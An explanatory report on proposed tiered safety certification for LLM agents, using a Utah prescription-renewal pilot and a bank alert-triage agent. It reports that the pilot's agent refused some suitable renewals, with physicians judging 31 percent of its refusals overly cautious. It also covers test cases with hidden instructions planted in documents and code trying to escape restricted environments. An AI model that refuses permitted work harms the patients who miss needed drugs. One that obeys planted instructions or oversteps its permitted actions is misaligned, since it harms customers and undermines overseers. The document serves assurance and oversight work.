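# Tiered safety certification for LLM agents in healthcare and finance: what evidence it would need

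## What an LLM agent does in a hospital or a bank, and what a certificate would claim

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer text. In an LLM agent, such a model chooses and carries out steps through tools, such as a patient record system or a payment interface. Tiered safety certification is a proposed way to decide how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do without a person's approval. An independent body would examine the system and certify it for a stated degree of freedom, and more freedom would require stronger evidence. Several groups have proposed versions of this for LLM agents, including agents in healthcare and finance.

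### From answering to acting

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. If the chatbot gets a dose wrong, someone still has to read the answer, believe it and write the prescription. An agent with the right tool can send the prescription itself. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from a group around the non-profit MLCommons, makes the same distinction, describing agents as systems that call other software and can change something in the world by doing so. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Tools are the more useful marker for certification, because an assessor can inspect which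 ones an agent has and what it did with them.

Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. Reading a file has no side effects, and a person can throw away a draft. Closing a case is "semi-reversible", a message to a customer is hard to take back, and nobody can undo a released wire payment or a report to a regulator. They argue that, on this measure alone, an agent that works entirely on its own but can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Access to sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably. Their list comes from finance, and a prescription does not fit it neatly. The pharmacy can cancel the order until the patient collects the drug, but nobody can reverse a dose once the patient has swallowed it.

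### An agent that renews repeat prescriptions

In early 2026 Utah let Doctronic, a company, test an AI system that renews prescriptions, under a twelve-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division. According to the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page (2026), the system can process renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It may not start a new drug, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system covers 192 drugs, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression.

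The pilot began with the cautious form of this agent. The agent questions the patient, checks the request and proposes a renewal, which a licensed practitioner must authorise before it goes to the pharmacy. In the freer form, the agent issues the renewal, and a physician reviews it afterwards or not at all. Sources differ on the step between the two. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and retrospective review for the next 1,000, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks 10 percent of cases. Seven months in, the pilot was still using the cautious form. Utah has meanwhile gone further with another company, Nolla Health, whose app issues first-time prescriptions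 for eight acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

Much of what can go wrong with a renewal comes from missing information. A renewal agent can draw on a log of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares such a log with a full electronic health record and lists what the log does not reliably show, including new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. An agent that relies on the log could therefore renew a dose that the patient's kidneys can no longer clear, or a drug that harms a fetus.

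Other harms develop slowly. The Utah Medical Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated therapy for months or years. Stanford Law School adds that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health issues, and automatic renewal removes that opportunity. The agent can also withhold a drug that the patient needs. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's own physicians judged 31 percent of the agent's refusals overly cautious.

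How bad such errors look depends on what the agent is compared with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that ordinary renewals often rest on limited information too. Covering clinicians work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. This is a fair point, but the office concedes in the same memorandum that missing information matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient. A certificate would have to state its comparison, because current practice includes both careful review by the patient's own doctor and hurried approval of queued requests, and an agent could do better than the hurried approval but worse than the careful review.

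### An agent that triages financial-crime alerts

Banks use software that monitors customers' transactions and raises an alert when a pattern resembles money laundering. An analyst then decides whether the alert needs further action. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent that handles two kinds of alert on retail accounts. One is for structuring, in which someone splits up cash to stay below reporting limits, and the other is for the rapid movement of funds through an account. In its cautious form, the agent reads the case, queries the transaction history, drafts a narrative and recommends an outcome, which an analyst must approve. It may not close the case, freeze the account, contact the customer or file a report.

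The freer form closes low-risk alerts by itself. Hsu and colleagues give an example from trade surveillance, where an agent closes low-scoring alerts with a written rationale. If an alert involves a restricted security or an unknown pattern, the agent escalates it, meaning it stops and hands the decision to a person. A bank could set up the retail agent in the same way. Both examples are illustrations, so the errors listed below for the alert agent are inferred from the task, whereas the main clinical risks come from documents about a live pilot.

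| Error | Who bears the harm | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal agent renews a drug that has become unsafe or that another doctor has stopped | The patient, and in pregnancy the fetus | Only until the patient takes the drug |
| Renewal agent renews for an impostor | The real patient, and whoever takes the drug | Only if someone notices before collection |
| Renewal agent keeps renewing a drug that no longer suits the patient | The patient, gradually | A doctor can change the drug, but the lost months remain |
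| Renewal agent refuses or delays a suitable renewal | The patient who misses doses | Usually, if someone notices quickly |
| Alert agent closes an alert on real laundering | Victims of the underlying crime, and the bank | The bank can reopen the case, but the money may have gone |
| Alert agent treats an innocent customer as suspicious | The customer | Yes, until the bank files a report |
| Alert agent invents a fact in a case narrative | The customer, the bank and investigators | Yes in a draft, no in a filed report |
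| Alert agent shares customer data outside the case | The customer | No |

Mistakes are also easier to discover with the renewal agent than with the alert agent. A bad renewal still passes through a pharmacy. Healthesystems, a company that has described the pilot's rules, notes that pharmacists can see which renewals the AI generated and can escalate any of them to a physician. The patient may also notice something wrong. A wrongly closed alert has no similar outside check, since a launderer has no reason to complain. A bank could therefore run the freer alert agent for months without a visible failure and learn very little from that about whether the agent was closing alerts correctly.

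### Certification, licences, approvals and declarations

Certification is a statement by a body independent of the maker and the user that a particular thing meets stated requirements, based on evidence the body has examined. A licence is permission from the state for a person or firm to practise, which the state can withdraw. Regulatory approval is an authority's decision that a product may be sold or used. In a self-declaration, the maker or user vouches for its own system. A certificate grants no permission by itself, although a regulator could require one before giving permission, and a hospital could refuse to install an agent without one.

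Utah's pilot fits none of these descriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) calls each agreement a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from regulation. The state waived rules that otherwise keep AI programs from handling prescriptions, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's note on the state's newer healthcare agreements, explains that they suspend only state enforcement. They do not shield the company from liability or change the professional standard of care.

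One rule in the newer agreements does resemble certification. Before physicians reduce their review of Nolla Health's acne prescriptions, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95 percent of cases and miss no "hard stops", cases where the patient does not qualify for the drug, according to Holland & Knight. The second condition is a floor, so a single missed hard stop blocks the reduction however high the agreement rate is. Still, passing only lets one company operate with less physician review under one state's waiver, and does not give a hospital elsewhere a statement it can rely on.

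### Autonomy tier and assurance level

People use "tier" for two scales. The autonomy tier is how much the agent may do without a person's approval. The assurance level is the strength and independence of the evidence behind a claim about the agent.

Driving automation offers a precedent for autonomy tiers. SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, sorts automated driving into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe state if no one takes over. The levels describe how the driver and the machine divide the work, not how well the car drives. Hsu and colleagues adapted their autonomy tiers partly from this standard. In their scheme, the cautious alert agent is at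 a tier where a person approves every material action. The alert-closing agent is one tier higher, where the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain.

The precedent for assurance levels is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It has seven evaluation assurance levels. At the lowest, evaluators check that the security functions work as described, and at the highest, the developer must also supply a formal mathematical verification of the design. A higher level means that the evaluators examined more and required more proof, not that the product has more security features. Hsu and colleagues cite this as a model for their own levels, which go from the institution's description of its agent, to tests that the institution runs, to tests that an independent assessor runs.

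An agent's autonomy and its level of assurance can vary independently. An alert agent that only recommends could have passed extensive outside testing, while one that closes alerts could be backed only by the bank's own claims. A tiered certification scheme links the two scales by setting a minimum assurance level for each autonomy tier. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of those minimums to the firm that deploys the agent, or to a standards or regulatory body.

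Capability is easy to mistake for autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weaker one run alone on a narrow and simple task. They propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, and they want evaluators to measure autonomy separately from capability. In the two examples, a bank or health company could turn the cautious agent into the freer one by removing an approval step, without changing the underlying model. A high score on a test of medical or financial knowledge would not be enough to decide whether the company should remove that step.

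### Why the certificate must cover the deployment

A deployment is one agent as installed. Hsu and colleagues identify it by its model and version, the surrounding software, the tools, the access credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and the time when this configuration was in force. The same product poses quite different risks depending on whether it has read-only access in a test environment or credentials for the bank's live systems. Documents may not show which of these a bank has, since a policy can specify read-only access while the actual credential permits changes.

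The Utah pilot shows how much an agent's safety can depend on things other than the model. Clinical experts removed several higher-risk drugs from the list before launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and asked for screening questions about bleeding before every refill of blood thinners such as apixaban. It also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records. Each of these measures changes which patients the agent could harm without requiring a different model.

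A certificate for a deployment would therefore need a bounded claim. Hsu and colleagues write its scope as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where D is the deployment, T the autonomy tier, O the operating domain (the tasks, data, people and conditions for which the claim holds), A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the controls around the agent. For the cautious alert agent, T is approval of every outcome by an analyst, and O is retail alerts for structuring and rapid movement of funds. A⁺ covers reading, analysing, drafting and recommending, A⁻ includes closing cases and filing reports, and C includes read-only access to customer data. A claim for the cautious renewal agent might cover renewals of up to 90 days, for listed drugs only, with no new prescriptions or dose changes and with a physician authorising each one.

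Every part of such a claim can turn out to be false. The part about actions, for example, is false if the agent's credentials allow it to close a case. In the worked example, the claim expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools, alert types or controls change materially. It covers operational reliability and leaves fairness, explainability and the adequacy of cybersecurity to other assessments.

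Certifying each deployment would be expensive. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform, and no assessor could examine all of them one by one. Hsu and colleagues would let assessors reuse a vendor's test results as supporting evidence. They would also have assessors examine the platform once to establish a limit on what any agent built on it can do, then apply that finding to each agent. This makes the task more manageable, although a flaw in the platform would then undermine every claim that rests on it. The limit also covers only containment, so a bank that built its alert agent on such a platform would still need separate evidence that the agent closes the right alerts.

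## The proposed tiers and the evidence each asks for

Existing certificates for AI management, such as ISO/IEC 42001, assess the organisation that runs an agent. Since 2025, several groups have proposed schemes that assess the system itself. The groups broadly agree that an agent with more freedom needs stronger evidence, but their schemes would put the same agent on very different levels and accept very different evidence.

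### One agent on four scales

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help with particular steps. At level 2 the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user about preferences or expert knowledge. At level 4 the user is only an approver, whom the agent contacts when it gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

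Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, sort medical systems by what they may do with information about a patient. An L0 system explains things in general terms, such as what an MRI scan is. An L1 system extracts and combines records, such as by pulling the list of medicines out of a discharge note. An L2 system makes a recommendation about a particular patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate. An L3 system uses tools to draft an order for a clinician to sign. L3 is the highest level, and Ye and colleagues mention agents that carry out steps without a signature only as a future possibility, limited to pre-approved, low-risk steps.

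Hsu and colleagues define each tier by what the agent does and by who or what takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nothing changes, because the person is already in charge |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each at a person's request | The person carries on |
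| T2 | Works through a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person carries on |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | A person takes over after a handover |
| T4 | Acts with no approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system goes into a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards |

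If nobody has specified a deployment's limits or fallback, it is labelled U, for "unprofiled", and carries no claim about its reliability. The tier also depends on what people do in practice, so an agent set up for T2 counts as T3 if the approval logs show that reviewers reflexively accept everything. A higher tier is not always more dangerous. Safety at T3 depends on a person who may have stopped paying attention, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent supervised by an unreliable person.

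Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose four levels for agents in regulated industries, including finance and healthcare. At L0 the agent suggests and a person approves every action. At L1 a person approves the agent's plan before it starts. At L2 the agent acts within set limits and escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3 it acts alone within those limits and reports afterwards.

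The table below applies these definitions to the cautious and freer versions of the agents in this report. The placements are inferences from the definitions, because none of the four groups classified these agents on the other groups' scales.

| Scale | A person approves every outcome | The agent settles clear cases and escalates the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, levels 1 to 5 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
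| Ye and colleagues, L0 to L3 (medical only) | L3 | No level |
| Hsu and colleagues, T0 to T4 | T2 | T3 |
| Tuan and Sanyal, L0 to L3 | L0 | L2 |

A hospital that saw only "L3" on a certificate would not know whether a doctor signs every order or the agent works alone and reports later.

Level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale covers both an agent that needs a signature for each consequential action and one that contacts a person only when it gets stuck, so a bank could not tell from a certificate for "at most level 4" whether the agent can close alerts by itself. They also define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for a repeat prescription is the patient. In the table, the user is the doctor or analyst who approves the outcome, because theirs is the role that matters for safety.

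### What an assessor would examine at each level

Feng and colleagues describe an autonomy certificate that specifies the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is meant to show that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The autonomy case resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The third party, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, runs its own private tests, then either issues the certificate or asks the developer to revise the agent or the argument. The developer must apply again if the agent gets new tools or a new environment, though the process may be faster for minor changes.

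A certificate of this kind limits how independently an agent can act, and other evidence is needed to show that its output is correct. An alert agent that always waited for an analyst could still qualify even if it recommended the wrong outcome half the time. Feng and colleagues accept this separation and suggest that an autonomy case could form one part of a wider safety case. For the alert agent, the autonomy case would support the claim that an analyst decides every alert, but the bank would need other evidence that the agent's recommendations are useful.

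They also sketch a test for finding an agent's level, called an assisted evaluation. The assessor first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds on at least a share T of them, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches T. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent at level 1 would need five rounds if every evaluation started without help, so they suggest starting from the level that seems most likely.

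This procedure mixes independence with competence, although the same authors argue for measuring them separately. Suppose an agent that handles alerts closes cases without asking anyone and often gets them wrong. It would fail the unassisted round and could receive a low level after more help, even though it had been acting entirely alone. A careful assessor might notice this in the records, but a certificate meant to cap an agent's freedom should depend first on which actions the agent can take without permission, which the assessor can check from its credentials and approval steps.

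Ye and colleagues base the evidence for each tier on what could go wrong in the system's role. For L0 they want evidence that explanations are accurate, complete and readable. For L1 they want evidence that the system extracts the right facts, misses no important ones and can trace each to its source. For L2 they also assess whether its reasoning is consistent, whether its stated confidence matches how often its decisions are correct (calibration), and how often its recommendations violate guidelines or ignore contraindications. For L3 the assessor also checks whether the system completes tasks under supervision, whether every tool call and order matches the clinical intent, and whether a record shows what data the system used and who approved the action.

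These requirements accumulate, so the renewal agent must meet those of the lower tiers too. Its prescribing tool might work perfectly while the step that reads the patient's records misses a line saying that a hospital doctor stopped the drug. The agent would then send a correctly formatted renewal for the stopped drug. The L1 evidence about missing facts would reveal this error, but testing only the prescribing step would not. Ye and colleagues also treat medical licensing exam questions as evidence for L0 and L1 only, so an excellent score would do little to justify letting an agent draft prescriptions, let alone issue them.

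Their work is a survey of existing tests, so it gives no pass marks, and no results for an agent that went through all four levels. It is most useful as a checklist of the kinds of evidence a renewal agent needs.

### How the Agent Reliability Profile is built

The most detailed proposal is the Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues circulated for comment in September 2026. A Profile is a short document about one deployment. Its central claim is the scope S(D) defined in the previous section. The full Profile adds four things to it:

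P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

where E is the evidence, with a note of where each item came from, and F is the list of floors and whether the deployment met them. V gives the period of validity and the changes that end it early. I identifies the deployment, the issuer and the method, and carries the signatures. The note of origin shows whether someone measured a fact, checked it against the running configuration, took it from a signed document or simply attested to it. A reader can then see that, for example, the claim of read-only access comes from a policy and that nobody has tested it.

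The twelve action classes begin with reading (A1), analysing (A2), drafting (A3), recommending (A4) and writing internal notes (A5). A6 covers committing something internally, such as closing a case, and A7 covers messages to outsiders. A8 covers bounded transactions, such as blocking a card, A9 covers moving funds, and A10 covers filing with a regulator. The last two classes are changing permissions or infrastructure (A11) and creating or empowering other agents (A12). They come last because they can expand the agent's abilities, so a mistake there may undermine the limits on every other class.

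The lists become harder to write when several agents work together. One agent might retrieve account data, another might prepare a payment and a third might submit it. Together they can find a reason for a payment and make it, which none of them could do alone. Hsu and colleagues would therefore record and test the actions of the whole group.

For operating domains, they list 52 possible uses in finance and expect the list to grow. The divisions are fairly fine. Triage of alerts for structuring and rapid movement of funds is one use, and triage for terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and shell companies is another. A bank could not apply a Profile from the first use to the second, even if the agent and the analysts were the same.

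The "control envelope" is their name for the safeguards around the agent. Their catalogue has 55 controls in six layers:

- the model, which might have to cite evidence for every statement or decline to make it
- the tools, which might have read-only credentials or a cap on transactions
- the surrounding software, which can log each tool call and hold an approval step
- the environment, which can separate the agent from live systems
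- the links between agents, where these exist
- the platform on which a firm builds its agents, where it uses one

The controls are layered because each layer catches different failures. An instruction to the model not to close cases may fail when a document contains a misleading command, but a credential without permission to close cases would still prevent it from doing so. The Profile records the controls the bank has chosen and tests whether they are in place. The bank and its regulator still decide whether those controls are enough.

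The four parts of the claim determine the tests. Depending on the tier, the assessor should concentrate on approvals, handovers or the safe state. The domain supplies the cases and the correct answers, the action lists show which actions to try to provoke, and the controls show what should stop them. Hsu and colleagues want the cases to include routine work, difficult work, requests outside the domain, hidden instructions in documents, outdated data, failed tools and delayed handovers. They also want repeated runs, since the same model can respond differently to the same case.

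### Three assurance levels and the weakest part

At Level 1, software compiles an "Asserted Profile" from the institution's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. The agent is not run at this level, so the Profile shows only what the institution believes it has installed, though it may still expose a conflict between the institution's policy and the agent's actual credentials. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent in its own environment and produces a "Validated Profile". At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a "Verified Profile".

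Level 3 differs from Level 2 only in that an independent assessor runs the tests. Independence removes some of the incentive to report good results, but a weak set of cases will still produce weak evidence. The draft also does not specify who would qualify as an assessor or which conflicts of interest would rule someone out, so a Level 3 label has no agreed meaning yet.

A separate label shows whether an independent assessor has run the agent in a shared test environment, with hidden cases that change over time. The results would let a customer compare agents from different banks, but they do not raise the assurance level, because the shared environment differs from the one the agent works in.

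An institution can reach different assurance levels for different parts of the claim. Hsu and colleagues record one level each for the tier, the operating domain, the actions and the controls, and take the lowest as the headline:

L_headline = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

Suppose a bank pays an assessor to verify the alert agent's domain, actions and controls at Level 3, but offers only its written procedure as evidence that analysts approve every outcome. That last claim is only at Level 1, so the headline is Level 1 too, because it takes the lowest of the four levels. The average, 2.5, would have hidden that nobody had tested whether the analysts were really deciding. Using the lowest level is sensible for a safety certificate because a reader is likely to see the headline first and may never look at the details.

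The evidence about the tier is also the hardest for an outside assessor to supply. An assessor can bring test cases, but only the institution has records of how its staff handled the agent's recommendations, so even a Level 3 Profile would depend partly on records the bank produced.

### The alert agent under the Profile

The cautious alert agent is one of the draft's two worked examples, at T2 with permitted classes A1 to A4. The example sets four floors:

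- The agent never attempts to close a case, file a report or contact a customer.
- It never invents a fact in a case narrative.
- It recognises cases outside its domain at a rate above a mandatory threshold.
- It handles customer data correctly, and someone has verified this.

The first floor covers attempts as well as completed actions. If the agent tries to close a case and the credential blocks it, the agent still fails. This is stricter than asking whether any harm occurred, and it makes sense because only the credential prevented the prohibited action.

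At Level 1 the bank would compile its procedures and the settings of the case-management system. At Level 2 it would run the agent on test alerts. One might be an ordinary pattern of small cash deposits, which the agent should analyse and describe without adding anything to the record. Another might begin as a rapid movement of funds and turn out to involve a sanctioned company. Sanctions evasion is outside the assessed domain, so the agent should stop and escalate. A third might contain a customer's document with a hidden instruction to mark the case as harmless. At Level 3 an outside assessor would run such cases. The floors and the domain come from the draft, while the three test alerts illustrate the kinds of case it calls for.

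None of the four floors limits how much real laundering the agent may miss. The tests would measure whether its recommendations were correct, but the example sets no minimum for that. Omitting a minimum is defensible at T2, where an analyst makes every decision, but would not be for the freer agent. Even at T2, an analyst may be inclined to agree with a confident, well-written case for closing an alert.

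To turn the cautious agent into the freer one, the bank would move A6, closing a case, from the prohibited list to the permitted list. It would also raise the tier to T3 and replace the analyst's approval with escalation rules. Adding a more consequential class of action ordinarily voids the Profile, so the bank would need a new one. The new tests would cover the handover, including whether the agent escalates the right cases, what information it passes on and how long a person takes to gain competent control. The bank would also need a floor for wrongly closed alerts, but the draft gives no example of one. The draft's T3 example, a trade surveillance agent, is a single line in a table.

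### Floors and pass marks

Tuan and Sanyal set numerical thresholds for deployment. Their Trust Certificate covers one version of an agent and specifies its permitted actions, domain, level of autonomy, applicable regulations and the safety rules that must always hold. Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its regulations, and another LLM judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95 percent of the scenarios is approved for deployment. One that passes between 80 and 95 percent needs human review first, and the system blocks any agent that passes less than 80 percent.

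Using one overall pass rate is dangerous because an agent can be approved despite repeatedly breaking a safety rule. One of their examples is a compliance agent that may file reports of suspicious activity but must never tell the customer about them. If it failed nine of 200 scenarios, each time by telling the customer, its pass rate would be 95.5 percent and the formula would approve it. The certificate includes the safety rule, but breaking it does not by itself prevent approval. Under the Profile of Hsu and colleagues, a single attempt to contact a customer would block the cautious alert agent.

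Two proposals for the same profession can also differ widely. Tuan and Sanyal's compliance agent files reports with the authorities at L2, acting within its limits and escalating when it is uncertain. Hsu and colleagues class such a filing as irreversible, with legal effect, and prohibit their alert agent from making it. Tuan and Sanyal require more scenarios and a higher pass mark at higher levels of autonomy, but they publish only one pair of marks and do not say how these should rise from L0 to L3.

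A pass mark also means little if the scenarios omit important rules. In their pilot, Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios for fintech, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. Their method covered 48.3 percent of the requirements on average, but their design calls for at least 95 percent. The method did better than one that pairs invented user types with scenario categories, which covered 33.1 percent. Its advantage over asking a model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

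They also planted 25 faults in test agents. In the main run, their method's scenarios detected 40 percent of the faults, while those from the three alternatives detected 48 to 57 percent. An agent could therefore pass 95 percent of such a suite while breaking rules that the suite never tested. The pilot offers evidence about how to write scenarios but gives little reason to trust an agent that has passed them.

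### Reading the code and running the agent

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), from the Bengaluru company Algen.AI, grades how well an agent is engineered, regardless of its autonomy. Each assessed release of an agent receives zero to seven stripes. Assessors rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, including whether a run must eventually stop and whether actions with real effects wait for approval. They record the source of the evidence separately.

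| Grade | Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess the capability | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities that no run could show) |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, with integrity checks | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can run again | 0.95 |
| E5a | Runs in the assessor's own test environment | 1.00 |
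| E5b | Tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 |

Each capability scores (r/3) × e, where r is the rating and e is the credit. The overall score is the weighted average of these values, expressed out of 100, with more weight for capabilities whose absence could do more harm. Every 12.5 points earns a stripe. Under this formula, an excellent approval step that appears only in the manual scores slightly higher than an adequate one that the assessor found in the code, even though nobody has checked that the documented step exists. The documented step scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, and the one in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47.

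Three gates cap the number of stripes an agent can receive. The first keeps it at zero if it lacks basics such as a documented purpose. The second caps it at one if any of the main safeguards is less than adequate. The third caps it at two until someone has demonstrated the safety behaviours in actual runs. In a worked example from Naik and colleagues, an agent scores 51.25, enough for four stripes, but receives two because nobody has shown its safeguards in operation.

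Unlike the other groups, they specify a minimum number of trials for those demonstrations. Whoever runs the tests must repeat every scenario at least five times, and the agent must pass every time. The tests must include at least 20 cases in which outside material contains hidden instructions, at least ten tool failures or malformed results, and, for agents that run code, at least ten programs that try to escape their restricted environment. The developer's own runs are enough for stripes 3 and 4, though the assessor repeats a random sample of the scenarios where possible. Stripes 5 and 6 require a public test suite or the assessor's own tests, and stripe 7 requires independent testing.

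Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using only the agents' code and documentation. Because the group did not run the agents for the assessment, the rules limited each one to at most two stripes. This limit is not evidence of how the agents would have behaved. Seventeen agents received one stripe, one received two, and the level of the other 12 remained undecided.

The undecided cases arose from how the assessment worked. Three LLM judges rated each agent from a selection of its files, limited to 90,000 characters. They saw a median of 11 files per agent, from folders with a median of more than 130 text files. Whenever the judges could not rate a capability that a gate depended on, the material they needed was in the release but not in their selection.

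Repeat judging suggests that an agent's level depends heavily on which files the judges read. When a second panel read the same selections for all 30 agents, 27 received the same level. In another comparison, of 22 agents, the panel changed and so did the selection of files for most agents. Only 11 of the 22 received the same level, which is no better than chance given how common each level was. All the judges came from one family of models and no human experts checked the ratings, so even where the panels agreed, they may have made the same mistakes.

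This is the study's most useful result for a certifier, because a certificate based on documents could depend on which ones the assessor opened. A scheme would need to specify the documents in advance or let assessors ask for whatever they find missing. The threshold also matters, since 13 of the 30 levels changed when Naik and colleagues relaxed the safeguard gate from "adequate" to "basic". They had also revised their rules after seeing earlier results, and they describe the 30 agents as a development sample.

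They warn against using stripes as a certificate or as grounds for accepting an agent into use. Even seven stripes would not show whether the renewal agent chooses the right patients and drugs, which is the main question about it. The rating could show that its runs stop, its failures are visible and its prescriptions wait for approval where they should.

### Missing limits and missing trials

| Scheme | What it assesses | Rule for passing | Tried so far |
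|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | An agent with given tools in a given environment | Behaviour at or below the claimed level; the success threshold T has no value | No trial |
| Ye and colleagues | A medical system in a given role | Types of evidence, without pass marks | No trial; a survey of existing tests |
| Hsu and colleagues | One deployment | Every floor, with thresholds and number of runs still open | Worked examples |
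| Tuan and Sanyal | One version of an agent | 95 percent of scenarios | A pilot of scenario writing, and one account from a bank |
| Naik and colleagues | One released version | Gates and a score, with every required run successful | Code and documents of 30 public agents |

All the proposals except the medical survey tie the result to a particular version or configuration and require reassessment after significant changes. The proposals from Hsu and colleagues and Naik and colleagues also treat what the agent does separately from how well it has been checked, and neither lets a good average hide a serious failure. These are good principles, and a hospital or bank could adopt them before anyone agrees on the names of the tiers.

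The numerical thresholds are much less developed, and no scheme sets a maximum rate of harmful errors for a given tier. A regulator might want to know how many unsafe renewals an agent may issue in every 10,000, and how many test cases would show that it stays below that limit. The 95 percent pass mark and the five repetitions do not come from any such calculation. Naik and colleagues say they set their requirements by judgement, and Hsu and colleagues list the number of repeated tests among their open research questions. The right limit would also differ between the two agents, because a patient may take an unsafe drug within hours, while a bank can reopen a closed alert.

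There is even less evidence from real deployments. Tuan and Sanyal report running a screening agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese commercial bank, where it worked alongside the normal process without making decisions. The agent processed 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule converted Vietnamese names into plain Latin letters and dropped their accents. A test of the model alone could have missed this fault, which supports assessing the whole deployment. Tuan and Sanyal credit a "simulation gate" with finding the fault, but elsewhere in the paper they call the simulation runner and deployment gate proposed designs, so it is unclear how much of the scheme the bank used.

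Hsu and colleagues plan to begin more modestly, by checking whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Banks would then compile Level 1 Profiles for real agents and run their own tests. The group would abandon the effort if Profiles proved too expensive or did not help anyone make decisions. No group has shown that a better grade predicts fewer failures. Naik and colleagues propose to test this by attacking agents whose scores alone would earn them the same number of stripes. They predict that agents that fail the safeguard gate will commit more violations than those that pass, and they would treat ten percentage points as the smallest difference worth acting on.

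## What health and financial regulators require now

No American, European or Singaporean rule that applies to the two example agents requires a tiered certificate. Health regulators mostly assess whether a product is safe and effective for the use its maker intends, often before it can be sold. Financial supervisors mostly assess whether a firm manages its risks, and they continue to do so while it operates. A renewal agent may therefore need approval before any patient can use it, while a bank can usually start using an alert agent without prior approval.

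### When the FDA treats a renewal agent as a device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as one. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
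- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The cautious renewal agent could meet all four when it proposes a renewal, because it works from records and a practitioner decides. But the FDA judges each function of a product separately, so the exemption might not cover anything the agent tells the patient. The agency's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, also recommends that the software point out missing information. To follow this recommendation, the renewal agent would tell the doctor what a dispensing log can leave out.

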